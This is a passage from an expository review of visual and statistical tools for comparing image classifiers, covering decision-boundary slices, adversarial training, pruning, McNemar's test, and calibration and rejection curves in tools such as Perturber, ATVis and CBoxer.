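Somepalli and colleagues conclude that ResNet-18 and the vision transformer make similar predictions on test data but draw dramatically different boundaries. They also report that ResNet-18 was right on 95.3% of test images and the vision transformer on 75.5%, so the two must disagree on at least 19.8% of them, which casts doubt on the claim that their predictions are similar. Some of the difference on the slices may arise because the vision transformer is the weaker network. Comparing networks of similar accuracy would be a fairer test of architecture.

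Reproducibility also varied with width, the number of filters in each layer. The widest convolutional network in the study, WideResNet-30, was the most reproducible. The researchers also trained versions of ResNet-18 with width settings from 1 to 64 (the standard size), giving 20% of the training images wrong labels. Narrow and wide versions had smooth regions that recurred from run to run. Around a width of 10, where the network is just large enough to fit most of its training labels, the slices broke up into many small regions that changed with each run. The number of separate regions, averaged over 1,000 slices, peaked sharply near this width.

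The slices also showed how the networks fitted the wrong labels. The network of width 10 gave a mislabelled automobile its wrong label, but the image lay very close to the decision boundary. At width 64, the image lay in the middle of its own region.

Changes to training had smaller effects. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. Adding it to stochastic gradient descent raised ResNet-18's score from 83.7% to 87.2%, but raised the vision transformer's by less than 0.1 points. The researchers also describe stochastic gradient descent as more reproducible than Adam, another common training algorithm. That was true of ResNet-18 and the vision transformer, but VGG and MLP-Mixer scored slightly higher with Adam.

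The agreement between two ordinary runs provides a baseline for judging the effect of a change in training. Mixup, for example, trains a network on blends of pairs of images, much like those on the slices. A ResNet-18 trained with mixup agreed with one trained without it at 77.4% of points, compared with 83.7% for two ordinary runs. For the vision transformer, the figures were 80.8% and 75.1%, so mixup made no more difference than chance normally does. The mixup pair may have agreed more than the two ordinary runs because its networks started from the same weights.

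Distillation, in which one network learns from the outputs of another, had a more consistent effect. In almost every combination, it made the student's regions more like its teacher's than ordinary training from the same starting weights did.

Two networks can agree almost everywhere and share the same weaknesses, so a high reproducibility score is not evidence of robustness. Somepalli and colleagues measured how far images lay from the boundary by searching in 10 random directions from each image. For networks of width 10 and above, this distance grew with width, even for mislabelled images. It describes tolerance to random noise, and the distance in the worst direction can be very different.

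### How far away a near boundary can look

Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies at a distance D along the shortest path. Moving a distance t in another direction brings the image closer to the boundary by only t · |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between that direction and the shortest path. (If the direction points away from the boundary, the opposite one points towards it.) The boundary therefore appears at a distance of

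t = D / |cos θ|.

The factor of 1/√d for random noise arises because the squares of a direction's cosines with the d coordinate axes add up to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so a typical cosine is about 0.018. A boundary 0.5 away along its shortest path then appears 0.5 / 0.018, or about 28, away along a random direction. That is about half the greatest possible distance between two valid images, which is √3,072, or about 55.

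A slice does a little better than a single direction because it contains many directions. In a randomly oriented plane, the direction closest to the shortest path typically makes an angle with it whose cosine is √(2/3,072), or 0.026. In the example, the nearest boundary point on the slice would still be about 20 away.

Such a slice can also make the less robust of two networks look more robust. Suppose their boundaries lie 0.5 and 1 away from the same photograph, in unrelated directions. On a random slice, the closer boundary looks farther away with probability 1 / (1 + k²), where k is the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller. Here k is 2, so this would happen on one slice in five.

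Somepalli and colleagues draw each slice through three photographs rather than in random directions. A network that gives two of the photographs different classes must have a boundary somewhere between them, but the path from one photograph to another is rarely the shortest path to a boundary.

The grid is also too coarse to show the smallest distances. If two photographs are 20 units apart, a plot with 10% margins is 24 units wide, and 50 grid points across it are about 0.5 units apart. A boundary 0.2 units from a photograph could fall between two grid points and not show up, even if the slice ran straight towards it.

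### Fifty ways out of one image

To see the nearby boundary, a researcher has to search for it. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, search repeatedly around the same photograph. They first look for the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify it. They then look for the smallest one at right angles to the first, then the smallest at right angles to both, and so on. For each new perturbation δ, they minimise

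1 / L(x + δ) + κ · ‖δ‖.

L is the loss for the true class, so the first term rewards wrong answers. The second term penalises long perturbations, and the program adjusts κ to balance the two. The perturbed image must also have valid colour values and be misclassified. As with other attacks, the lengths found are upper limits on the true distances.

They found 50 such directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, in both a standard ResNet-50 and one adversarially trained on perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.5. The table shows the accuracy that remains after a perturbation of the stated length along either the first or the tenth direction.

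| L2 length | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

Both networks had classified all 100 images correctly, so the percentages appear to be scaled to accuracy on the full test set. Dividing by the accuracy at length 0 gives the share of the 100 images that kept their class. For the standard network, this share is 54% at a length of 0.1 and 2% at 0.25, so the median distance to the nearest boundary found is between those lengths. For the adversarially trained network, the median is between 0.5 and 1.

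The standard network is vulnerable in many directions. Even in the tenth direction, a step of length 0.25 changes the network's classification of 89% of the images. Paiton and colleagues also tested 100 random combinations of each image's directions, and the boundary was usually close there too. They take this as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or the result of sharp spikes in the boundary.

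The sampling may make the boundary seem closer than it is. The researchers counted a combination only if it reached the boundary before any colour value left the valid range. In some cases, this left as few as 40% of the combinations for the standard network. The excluded combinations probably include many in which the boundary was farther away.

Fifty directions are still very few out of 3,072. A random direction typically has only √(50/3,072), or 13%, of its length within the space they span. An attacker can easily find directions in this space, but a slice drawn without an attack will lie mostly outside it.

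Paiton and colleagues also found that the boundary curved less between two test photographs than between a photograph and an adversarial example. A slice through three photographs therefore gives a poor idea of the boundary's shape where an attacker would cross it. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter in both places.

Training affected distance and curvature much more than architecture did. The boundary was at a similar distance in the standard ResNet-50 and a much larger standard WideResNet, while adversarial training moved it several times farther away in the same architecture. Somepalli and colleagues found large differences between architectures, but they didn't include adversarially trained networks, and their score measures agreement over a whole plane. The two results are compatible because an architecture can change the layout of the regions between photographs without moving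 the nearest boundary very far.

### Drawing a slice along an attack

Paiton and colleagues also drew slices with an adversarial direction as one axis. These slices show the boundary at the distance where the attack found it, which avoids the factor of 28. But in some of them, the boundary is close along the adversarial axis and bulges far outwards between the axes, so a different second axis could give quite a different impression of the same image.

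A slice along one network's adversarial direction is unfair for comparing two networks, because it shows the first network at its weakest and the second in a direction that may hardly affect it. Drawing a slice for each network along its own adversarial direction would fix this, but would lose the shared inputs that make slices attractive. It is better to draw a single plane through the photograph and both adversarial examples. Both networks can then classify the same images, and each picture includes the nearest boundary that the attack found for that network. The two attacks should be equally strong.

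### EasyRobust: does one picture show a robust model?

In *EasyRobust*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) present a software toolkit for training and testing robust image classifiers, which includes a tool for drawing slices. The vertical axis follows the adversarial gradient at a chosen photograph, and the horizontal axis is a random direction at right angles to it. Their example compares a normal ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They write that a robust model's slice should generally have fewer colours and give the largest area to the correct class, and that their pictures confirm this.

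The vertical axis is a sensible choice, since it points towards a likely weakness. But it depends on a single gradient, which can point in a poor direction or, with gradient masking, hide the weakness. The random horizontal axis adds little. If the boundary is flat and the gradient points straight at it, this axis runs parallel to the boundary. Each network also has its own gradient, so the two pictures generally show different planes.

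The number of colours depends heavily on how far the axes extend. For the networks that Paiton and colleagues measured, an axis reaching 0.1 along the nearest adversarial direction would stay in the correct colour for about half the images, even with the standard network, while an axis reaching 2 would leave it for 97% of the images, even with the adversarially trained network. Two pictures are comparable only if their axes cover the same distance in the original units.

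We also have little reason to expect a robust network to have fewer classes nearby. Paiton and colleagues recorded which wrong class lay across the boundary in each of the 50 directions, and calculated the entropy of these classes. In ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes. For deer, it rose from 1.41 to 1.98. In the larger WideResNet, it rose for only six of the ten. The wrong classes lay farther away in the adversarially trained networks, so a small plot might still show fewer colours because of that distance. Colour alone is a bad guide to robustness, since ordinary networks can also give plots of random pixels a single colour.

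Even a carefully drawn picture covers only one photograph. Mao and colleagues also tested their adversarially trained ResNet-50 with AutoAttack, allowing each colour value to change by up to 4 steps out of 255. Its accuracy fell from 65.1% on clean images to 34.9% under attack, so the attack succeeded on nearly half of the images the network had classified correctly. An accurate slice could therefore make the same network look safe or fragile, depending on the photograph.

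The AutoAttack results are much better evidence of robustness because they cover 5,000 images and use a stated perturbation limit. They can also reveal differences too small to see in a few slices. When Mao and colleagues added squeeze-and-excitation modules, which let a network reweight its filters for each image, clean accuracy rose from 65.1% to 66.7%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 34.9% to 33.6%.

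## Perturber and related tools: a network beside its adversarially trained or pruned version

A classifier may face natural changes and corruptions as well as adversarial changes. Natural changes affect the scene or the viewpoint, such as when an object turns or the background differs. Corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression degrade the picture but leave its content recognisable. A network that resists adversarial changes may handle the other two kinds badly, so calling it "more robust" means little without saying which kind of change it resists.

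### A scene on sliders

*Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) describes Perturber, a web application that draws a 3D scene, feeds the image to two networks and displays both responses while the user alters the scene. The main object is a dog, a cat, a fire truck or a race car, and users can upload others. Because a computer draws the scene, the user can change one thing at a time, such as the viewpoint, lighting or background, which usually vary together in a collection of photographs.

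Perturber lets users change the input in more than 20 ways. They can move the camera, replace or blur the background, remove the object's texture, shift the colours, filter out fine or coarse detail, and cut the image into patches and shuffle them. They can also morph the dog into the cat, with separate sliders for shape and texture.

Perturber makes adversarial changes by running PGD against whichever of the two networks the user selects. The first step takes about 10 seconds on a powerful home computer, so the user computes the perturbation once and then fades it in and out with a slider. Both networks receive the same perturbed image, so the unselected network faces only an attack transferred from the other.

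The prediction view lists each network's five highest-ranked classes with their probabilities or raw scores. The neuron activation view shows which parts of the image activate selected neurons. It also shows a feature visualisation next to each neuron, which is an artificial image computed to activate that neuron strongly.

Comparing the same neuron in two networks makes sense only if it has a similar function in both, which isn't the case when the networks are trained from different random weights. Sietzen and colleagues therefore started with Inception-V1 trained on ImageNet and trained two further versions from its weights, one on images attacked with PGD and the other on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet repainted in different artistic styles. They stopped training when the right class was missing from the top five predictions for about half the training images. Because those images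 were attacked or repainted, the error on ordinary photographs may be much lower, but a fair comparison would need that figure too.

According to Sietzen's *Visual Analytics for Convolutional Neural Network Robustness*, the display updates about 5 times a second when it compares two networks' predictions on a 2018 MacBook Pro. It updates more than 40 times a second when it shows a single network's neurons on a gaming laptop.

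### A dog without fur

Earlier research had found that networks trained on ImageNet depend heavily on texture, and Sietzen and colleagues used Perturber to look for this effect. The standard network did not predict a cat when they gave a dog the shape of a cat, but it did when they gave the dog a cat's texture and kept its shape.

With the texture removed, the standard network identified the smooth dog as a piggy bank. The adversarially trained network called it a Siberian husky, and the network trained on repainted images also kept predicting a dog breed. The network trained on repainted images even recognised a black silhouette of the dog as a white wolf while the silhouette turned, whereas the standard network's answers were unstable.

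Shuffling patches reversed the ranking. The standard network still predicted a dog breed after the researchers cut the image into a 7 × 7 grid and rearranged the pieces, while the network trained on repainted images was more sensitive. By the usual definition, the standard network is more robust to this change. But its answer is stable because it makes little use of how the parts are arranged. That is hardly a strength, since stability is desirable only when the change should leave the answer the same.

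### What five researchers noticed

Five machine learning researchers then tried Perturber, four of them thinking aloud in video calls of about an hour each. Two had helped design the tool, and a third joined the design work afterwards. All three are co-authors of the paper, so the group was not independent.

They mostly tried to make the networks fail. Three of them were surprised by how vulnerable the adversarially trained network seemed to geometric changes such as zooming and rotation. Two noticed that it was very sensitive to the background. It gave the class "racer" a probability of 11% when the race car was on grass and 7% when the background was plain green. Blurring the background had little effect on the standard network.

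After an attack designed to make the networks classify the image as a badger, the probability of "fire engine" was 0.1% for the standard network and 6% for the adversarially trained one. One participant concluded that attacks affected only the standard network. To support that conclusion, he would need the probabilities before the attack and a separate attack on each network.

Sietzen and colleagues tested the observations about backgrounds and rotation on a different pair of networks, a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, because an hour with a few rendered objects is enough to form a hypothesis but not to confirm it.

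### Backgrounds that mislead

The first test used the Background Challenge, a collection of real photographs whose objects appear on backgrounds chosen to mislead a classifier. The standard ResNet-50 was right 22.3% of the time. The adversarially trained one was right 12.3% of the time, barely better than the 11.1% expected from guessing.

These two figures alone don't prove that adversarial training increased the network's dependence on backgrounds. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and a less accurate network would probably do worse on any difficult photographs. A better test would be to compare each network's accuracy before and after the background changes.

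*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) reports such a test for a larger set of models. When objects appeared on backgrounds from other classes, nine of the ten models trained against L2 perturbations lost more accuracy than the standard models, but only five of the ten trained against L-infinity perturbations did. The relative loss was 18.9% for a ResNet-50 trained with an L2 limit of 5, and 9.7% for a standard ResNet-50. A relative loss of 18.9% would take a network from 80% accuracy to about 65%. Lower starting accuracy can't by itself explain a larger relative loss, so this is stronger evidence than the Background Challenge result.

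The table lists these results alongside those from Paiton and colleagues' adversarial test in the previous section. All the networks are ResNet-50s, but their training data and perturbation limits differ.

| Change | Measure | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation of L2 length 0.5 | Accuracy left | 0% | 65.4% |
| Misleading background | Accuracy left | 22.3% | 12.3% |
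| Background from another class | Relative loss of accuracy | 9.7% | 18.9% |

The results don't contradict each other, because adversarial training protects only against perturbations up to a set size, here an L2 norm of 5. An ImageNet network typically receives 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. If a new background changes half of these numbers by 0.2, the change has an L2 norm of about 55, which is 11 times the limit, so the training doesn't guarantee robustness to it.

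This explains why adversarial training might not help, but not why it makes the network worse. One plausible reason is that small perturbations easily disrupt fine details, so adversarial training reduces the network's reliance on them. The network may then depend more on broad features, including the colour of the grass behind a car.

### Turning the object

For the second test, Sietzen and colleagues rendered each of Perturber's four objects from seven angles between −70° and 70°. They repeated this for two camera tilts and two distances, which gave 28 views per object. For each combination of tilt and distance, they chose the view at −23.3° as a reference and calculated a fluctuation score:

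f = Σ ‖l* − l(v)‖ / s

l* is the list of scores for the ten highest-ranked classes in the reference view, and l(v) is the list of scores for the same classes in view v. The divisor s is the standard deviation of all class scores in the reference view. If s is 2 and the difference l(v) − l* has length 6, view v adds 3 to the total.

Dividing by s makes the comparison fairer, because any difference in softmax temperature cancels out. But the formula measures how much the scores move, so a network can have a high fluctuation score without ever changing its prediction.

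The adversarially trained network fluctuated considerably more on three of the four objects. If each network were equally likely to fluctuate more on any object, the adversarially trained one would do so on at least three of the four about 31% of the time. Sietzen says both hypotheses were confirmed, but the evidence about rotation is much weaker than the evidence about backgrounds.

Sietzen also used Perturber to develop a way to make a ResNet-18 more robust to adversarial examples with a negligible loss of accuracy. The method trains a network adversarially, copies its early layers into a new network and freezes them, then trains the remaining layers normally. An engineer could reuse the same early layers in several networks and do the adversarial training only once.

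### ATVis: following images through training

Perturber includes saved versions of its networks from different stages of training, but shows their responses to only one scene at a time. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) designed *ATVis* for researchers. It follows the images of CIFAR-10 through every epoch (one pass through the training data) of adversarial training.

A line chart in ATVis shows accuracy on clean and attacked images for both the standard and the adversarially trained network. The attack is a ten-step PGD that may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. ATVis also calculates perturbation stability, the share of images whose predicted class stays the same under attack, whether or not it is correct. Suppose that after an attack on 100 images, a network is still right on 50 and gives the same wrong answer as before on 10. Its robust accuracy is 50%, but its perturbation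 stability is 60%, because unchanged wrong answers also raise the stability score.

ATVis estimates each image's distance to the decision boundary, which Zhu and colleagues call the margin. It uses the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which, like DeepFool, repeatedly approximates the boundary as flat and moves towards it. It also counts the PGD steps needed to make the network misclassify the image. This count is cruder because once the image reaches the attack's limit, further steps only search within it. If each step changes a colour value by 2 out of 255, an image can reach the limit of 8 in four steps.

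The user can select an image to see two charts, one for each network, showing the image's margin and PGD step count at every epoch. Red diamonds mark epochs in which the network misclassified the unattacked image. A table lists every image's average margin, the change in its margin after adversarial training and the number of times its label flipped, so the user can sort the images to find unusual cases.

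Final accuracy figures don't show this history. If accuracy on 10,000 clean images falls from 95% to 85%, the network may have begun to misclassify 1,000 images, or begun to misclassify 1,400 and corrected 400 others. With ATVis, a researcher can see which images changed and when, whether an image had been close to the decision boundary for many epochs, and whether the standard network ever had difficulty with it. Two networks with the same robust accuracy can also have very different margins, because an image that barely survives the attack counts the same as one with a wide margin.

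Another view shows the selected image with its nearest neighbours by pixel distance, ten from the same class and ten from other classes. It draws the decision boundary as a thick ring and places each image according to its margin. Zhu and colleagues chose a ring over a straight line because real boundaries are curved. But the ring doesn't show the boundary's actual shape, so readers can rely only on the distances from it.

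### A frog, a boundary and some cats

Two experts used ATVis to study how adversarial training affects a network. One started with the usual trade-off: the standard network had almost no robust accuracy, while the adversarially trained one had much more but was less accurate on clean images. He noticed a jump in accuracy at epoch 100 and selected an image of a frog from a part of the embedding plot where several classes mixed. At that epoch, an attack could make the standard network classify the frog as a horse and the adversarially trained one classify it as a cat. From epoch 119, the image's margin in the adversarially trained network was large enough to withstand the attack.

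One of the frog's neighbours moved in the opposite direction. Between epochs 100 and 103, it approached and crossed the boundary, so the network misclassified the original image. It crossed back and forth during adversarial but not standard training. The expert suggested that pushing the boundary away from some images had moved it past this one, and that such cases may explain the loss of clean accuracy.

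The expert's suggestion is reasonable, but one image out of 50,000 can't establish it. Many training recipes lower the learning rate at a fixed epoch, often epoch 100, and such a drop may have caused the jump and moved the boundary everywhere. A researcher could test the explanation by retraining without the neighbours and checking whether the image still crossed the boundary.

The other expert sorted the images by PGD steps to find those that the adversarially trained network always misclassified. Many showed cats. One was such a poor photograph that even a person would struggle to recognise the animal. Another clearly showed a cat, and the standard network had almost always classified it correctly, with a comfortable margin. Adversarial training had made performance on this image worse, which an average would not show.

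He also found that many of the misclassified cats' nearest neighbours were misclassified cats too, and concluded that such images cluster and impair the predictions around them. But this shows clustering only if the share of misclassified neighbours is higher than the overall error rate for cats. If the network misclassifies 40% of all cats, on average about four of a cat's ten nearest cats will be misclassified even without clustering. And if the errors cluster, the images may all be difficult for the same reason, rather than impairing the predictions around them.

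Zhu and colleagues later interviewed these two experts, who had also helped define the requirements for ATVis, and a third who had not. All three considered it effective for exploring adversarial training. Two asked for adjustable PGD settings and more types of attack. The case studies produced specific ideas to test, but ATVis doesn't offer natural changes like Perturber's, so it can't show whether the network became more dependent on backgrounds while its margins grew.

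### Networks with most of their weights removed

Pruning removes weights from a network to make it smaller. An engineer might remove the weights closest to zero and then retrain the rest. A pruned network can match the accuracy of the original, or "dense", network on clean images but differ from it on corrupted images. *Understanding Robustness Lottery* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for investigating why.

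It includes an unusual kind of pruned network called a multi-prize ticket (MPT). To make one, an algorithm starts with a large network of random weights and learns which weights to keep, without training them.

The tool uses the embedding X in the layer just before the class scores. Each class i has a list of weights Wᵢ, which Li and colleagues call its class direction. Leaving out any bias, the score for class i is

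Wᵢ · X = ‖Wᵢ‖ · ‖X‖ · cos θᵢ,

where θᵢ is the angle between the embedding and the class direction. The tool shows this angle, the embedding's length ‖X‖, and a margin that measures the distance from the embedding to the nearest decision boundary:

margin = the smallest (Wᵢ − Wⱼ) · X / ‖Wᵢ − Wⱼ‖ over all other classes j

The margin is negative if the network misclassifies the image. Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an image of a cat has the embedding (3, 1). The scores are 3 for cat and 1 for dog. The embedding's length is 3.16, its angle to the cat direction is 18° and its margin is 2/√2, or 1.41. Doubling the embedding to (6, 2) leaves the angle at 18°, doubles the length and margin, and raises the confidence from 0.88 to 0.98.

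This margin is a distance between embeddings, whereas the margin in ATVis is a distance between images. A small change to an image may move its embedding a long way, so a large margin here doesn't guarantee robustness. The margin also depends on the scale of the embedding, as the movement of embeddings in AdvEx does, and that scale can differ between networks that make identical predictions. The angle doesn't depend on scale, so it is safer for comparing two networks, provided their embeddings have the same number of dimensions, because angles tend towards 90° in higher dimensions. Li and colleagues removed individual weights rather than whole neurons, so each pruned network's embeddings had as many dimensions as the original's.

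One view draws each image as a line across parallel axes, with one axis for the angle to each class direction and others for length, margin and probability. Adding fog to photographs of airplanes moved more of them close to the direction for birds. Some clean photographs that the network classified correctly with high probability were already fairly close to another class direction, and these were often fragile.

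### Trucks under JPEG compression

Li and colleagues compared three versions of VGG-16, each about 91% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. JPEG compression reduced accuracy to 72% for the dense network and 83% for the MPT. The results for trucks also include a network that was retrained after 90% of its weights were removed.

| Version of VGG-16 | Clean trucks | Compressed trucks | Loss in points |
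|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 93.3% | 82.9% | 10.4 |
| 90% pruned, retrained | 94.4% | 85.0% | 9.4 |
| MPT, 90% pruned | 94.3% | 91.7% | 2.6 |

The second row is weak support for the researchers' view that having fewer weights makes a network more resilient. The pruned and retrained network correctly classified 21 more of the 1,000 compressed trucks in the test set (2.1%), and about half of that gain was already there on clean images. The MPT also had 90% of its weights removed but lost far less accuracy, so the number of weights can't be the main explanation.

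In the plots, the MPT's angles were larger on average than the dense network's but varied much less, and compression hardly changed them. The experts working on the project proposed that this geometry makes the network less sensitive to corruption, and that training should include geometric constraints as well as accuracy. Testing this would require training a network with such constraints and measuring its accuracy on corrupted images. Without that test, the stable angles may only be another description of the stable predictions rather than their cause.

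The researchers also checked the margin, angle and length on whole test sets. They made 95 corrupted copies of each image, using 19 types of corruption at five strengths, and counted how many the network classified correctly. For three networks on CIFAR-10, this count had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.82 with the margin, −0.81 to −0.86 with the angle, and only 0.34 to 0.58 with the length. Images closer to their class direction therefore tended to be classified correctly under more corruptions. On ImageNet, the correlation was 0.67 to 0.72 with the margin and −0.04 to 0.52 with the length. Length mainly affects confidence, so a long embedding can make a prediction more certain without making it much more resistant to corruption.

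The correlation with the margin is strong partly because misclassified images have negative margins, and a network that gets the clean image wrong will usually get most of its corrupted copies wrong too. Repeating the calculation with only correctly classified images would show how much the margin adds to knowing whether the clean image was classified correctly.

The tool also showed that networks responded very similarly to Gaussian blur and zoom blur, and that their responses to changes in brightness or saturation were close to those on clean images. An average over all 19 corruptions therefore counts some weaknesses more than once and includes changes that hardly test the network, so two networks with the same average may differ widely on fog or JPEG compression.

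Four experts guided the design in interviews twice a month over seven months, and all four are co-authors. Li and colleagues demonstrated the tool through examples developed with these experts, and did not test whether outside researchers could reach the same conclusions from the plots.

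## CBoxer and images made to split two models: comparing predictions item by item

An engineer can compare two classifiers by running both on the same test items and looking at the items where their predictions differ. This needs no map or slice, so no projected layout can distort the result. Suppose two image classifiers, A and B (not the linear pair from earlier), classify the same 1,000 photographs.

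| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 860 | 50 |
| A wrong | 30 | 60 |

A is right on 910 photographs and B on 890, so their accuracies are 91% and 89%. A and B are both right or both wrong on the 920 photographs in the top left and bottom right cells, so the whole difference comes from the other 80, on which only one of them is right. If A and B were equally accurate in general, each of those 80 would be equally likely to favour either one.

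McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, measures how far the split is from even. With b and c as the numbers of items that only A and only B got right, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (50 − 30)² / 80 = 400 / 80 = 5.0.

Equally accurate classifiers would produce a value at least this large about 2.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.025), so A is probably more accurate. With a tenth as many photographs in the same proportions, the accuracies would still be 91% and 89%, but the split would be 5 to 3 and the statistic only 0.5. Eight coin tosses split at least that unevenly 73% of the time. The same applies to robust accuracy, where "right" means "right under attack", so a two-point gap on 100 attacked images could easily be chance.

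The two accuracy figures are not enough to run the test. Raschka's guide *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives two cases in which one model scores 99.7% and the other 99.6% on 10,000 items, but the disputed items split 11 to 1 in the first case (p = 0.004) and 25 to 15 in the second (p = 0.11). The χ² approximation is poor when few items are in dispute, so researchers calculate the coin-toss probability exactly instead. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) does this when there are fewer than 25 disputed items. A lopsided split can be convincing even in a tiny test. In a 20-item example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), one method corrects eight of another's mistakes and adds one, which gives an exact p of 0.04.

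McNemar's test compares two particular trained networks, not their architectures, because it leaves out the differences between training runs.

### Boxer: finding the items that differ

*Boxer* (Gleicher, Barve and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool for examining the items behind such counts. Every bar in a bar chart and every square in a confusion matrix (a table of true classes against predicted ones) is a "box" that stands for a set of test items. The user clicks one box to select its items in cyan and another to select a second set in magenta. Coloured stripes in all the other boxes then show how many of their items belong to each selection.

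The user can also combine the two selections by taking their overlap, their union or the items in one but not the other. In the example above, A made 90 errors and B made 110. Removing the photographs A got wrong from those B got wrong leaves the 50 that only A got right. A histogram of brightness, for example, would show whether most of them are dark.

One use case in *Boxer* shows why this can matter for robustness. A classifier sorted early modern plays into four genres using five linguistic features. The researchers added small positive and negative changes to one feature at a time and ran the classifier again. Changing the "person property" feature left the accuracy about the same, so the classifier would look insensitive to it in an ordinary summary. But when they selected the plays that the classifier had originally misclassified, they found that it now classified 20% of them correctly.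 It must therefore have misclassified a similar number of plays that it had originally classified correctly.

McNemar's statistic would be close to zero in this case, so a low value doesn't mean that two classifiers give the same answers.

### Equal accuracy, different certainty

Boxer treats confidence as just another feature of each item. *Trinary Tools for Continuously Valued Binary Classifiers* (Gleicher, Yu and Chen, 2022) introduces CBoxer, an extension of Boxer for classifiers that answer a yes/no question with a score between 0 and 1. The user sets two thresholds that split the scores into "no", "unsure" and "yes". With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, a score of 0.55 counts as unsure. The split is useful even if the final classifier must always answer yes or no, because it lets the user select all the uncertain items with a click.

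CBoxer draws two curves to show how far a classifier's scores can be trusted. A reliability curve is the reliability diagram described earlier, drawn as a line. For a yes/no classifier, it compares the score with the share of items whose true answer is yes. If the scores are well calibrated, about 60 of 200 patients with scores near 0.3 should have the disease. A rejection curve plots the classifier's accuracy on the items it answers against the share it rejects, starting with the least certain. Recent work often draws the same trade-off as an accuracy–coverage curve, as in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), where coverage is the share of items the classifier answers.

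Three imaginary classifiers, P, Q and R, show how the two curves differ. Each is right on 800 of 1,000 items.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.95 on half the items, 0.65 on the rest | 0.99 on every item | 0.80 on every item |
| Accuracy at that confidence | 95% and 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Accuracy after rejecting half the items | 95% | about 80% | about 80% |

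If we plot accuracy against confidence, both of P's points lie on the diagonal. Q's only point is 19 percentage points below it, so Q is overconfident. R's only point is on the diagonal, so R is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help us identify wrong answers, and its rejection curve is as flat as Q's. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) uses a classifier like R to argue that calibration error can't replace an evaluation based on rejection.

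Strictly, the rejection curve measures how well confidence ranks the answers, though Gleicher and colleagues describe it as another way to assess calibration. Temperature scaling changes a yes/no classifier's confidence without changing the ranking, so it changes the reliability curve but not the rejection curve, provided the classifier rejects the scores closest to 0.5.

Their example with real data uses a benchmark for predicting whether a person's income is above a certain level. Logistic regression and naive Bayes (which treats the features as independent within each class) both had an F1 score of 0.783 on 1,500 people. F1 combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of true "yes" cases that the classifier finds. Naive Bayes gave many extreme scores, even to many of the people it misclassified, while many of logistic regression's errors had scores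 in the middle. When each classifier rejected about 20% of the people, logistic regression's F1 score rose above 0.9, while naive Bayes's barely changed.

The reliability curve was weaker evidence here because few people had mid-range scores. If a bin holds ten items with a confidence of 0.8, a perfectly calibrated classifier's point can easily land anywhere from 60% to 100%. CBoxer draws a bar chart of the number of items in each bin, which, according to *Calibrate* (2022), many reliability diagrams leave out.

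That paper also warns that opposite errors can cancel out within a bin. Suppose a bin contains 50 items with a confidence of 0.62, of which 39 are right, and 50 with a confidence of 0.78, of which 31 are right. The average confidence is 0.70 and the accuracy is 70%, so the point lies on the diagonal, although the confidence is off by 16 points in each group. Narrower bins would reveal this, but they hold fewer items and produce a more jagged curve. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) recommends a fixed rule such as isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises and doesn't require choosing bins.

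### Choosing a classifier for heart disease

Gleicher and colleagues' main use case compares three classifiers that predict heart disease: logistic regression, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and k-nearest neighbours (which uses the most similar patients in the training data). All three have an accuracy of about 87% and an F1 score of about 0.88. Missing a sick patient is worse than alarming a healthy one, and the classifier may output "unsure", which leads to further tests for the patient.

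The random forest is ruled out because its recall is substantially lower. Selecting its errors in CBoxer shows that most of the patients it misclassifies have the disease, and its rejection curve is still worse than the others' after tuning.

The other two are harder to choose between. They rank sick patients above healthy ones about equally well, as measured by AUROC, and both reliability curves look reasonable. But k-nearest neighbours gives extremely low scores to many of the sick patients it misses. An "unsure" band in the middle of the scale would not include these patients, so the user picks logistic regression.

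The user then sets the two thresholds. CBoxer draws a dot for each pair of values, coloured by accuracy or another measure, with smaller dots for pairs that reject more patients. The user chooses a pair that gives high recall and rejects 20% of patients.

Finally, the user checks whether the classifier treats men and women alike. Its errors are evenly distributed between the sexes, which would satisfy a typical fairness check. But when the user selects the rejected patients, they see that men are far more likely to get the answer "unsure". The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *(Continuous) Model Selection and Calibration Analysis*, an online walkthrough of the same case, adds that the classifier does better on the women it doesn't reject, but that its scores are better calibrated for men. The imbalance is not necessarily a mistake, since a middling score may be a fair assessment of a difficult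 case, but it would still send more men for further tests.

The paper and the walkthrough give no patient counts for these comparisons, so readers can't check whether the differences between the sexes are larger than chance would produce.

### Patterns that are only chance

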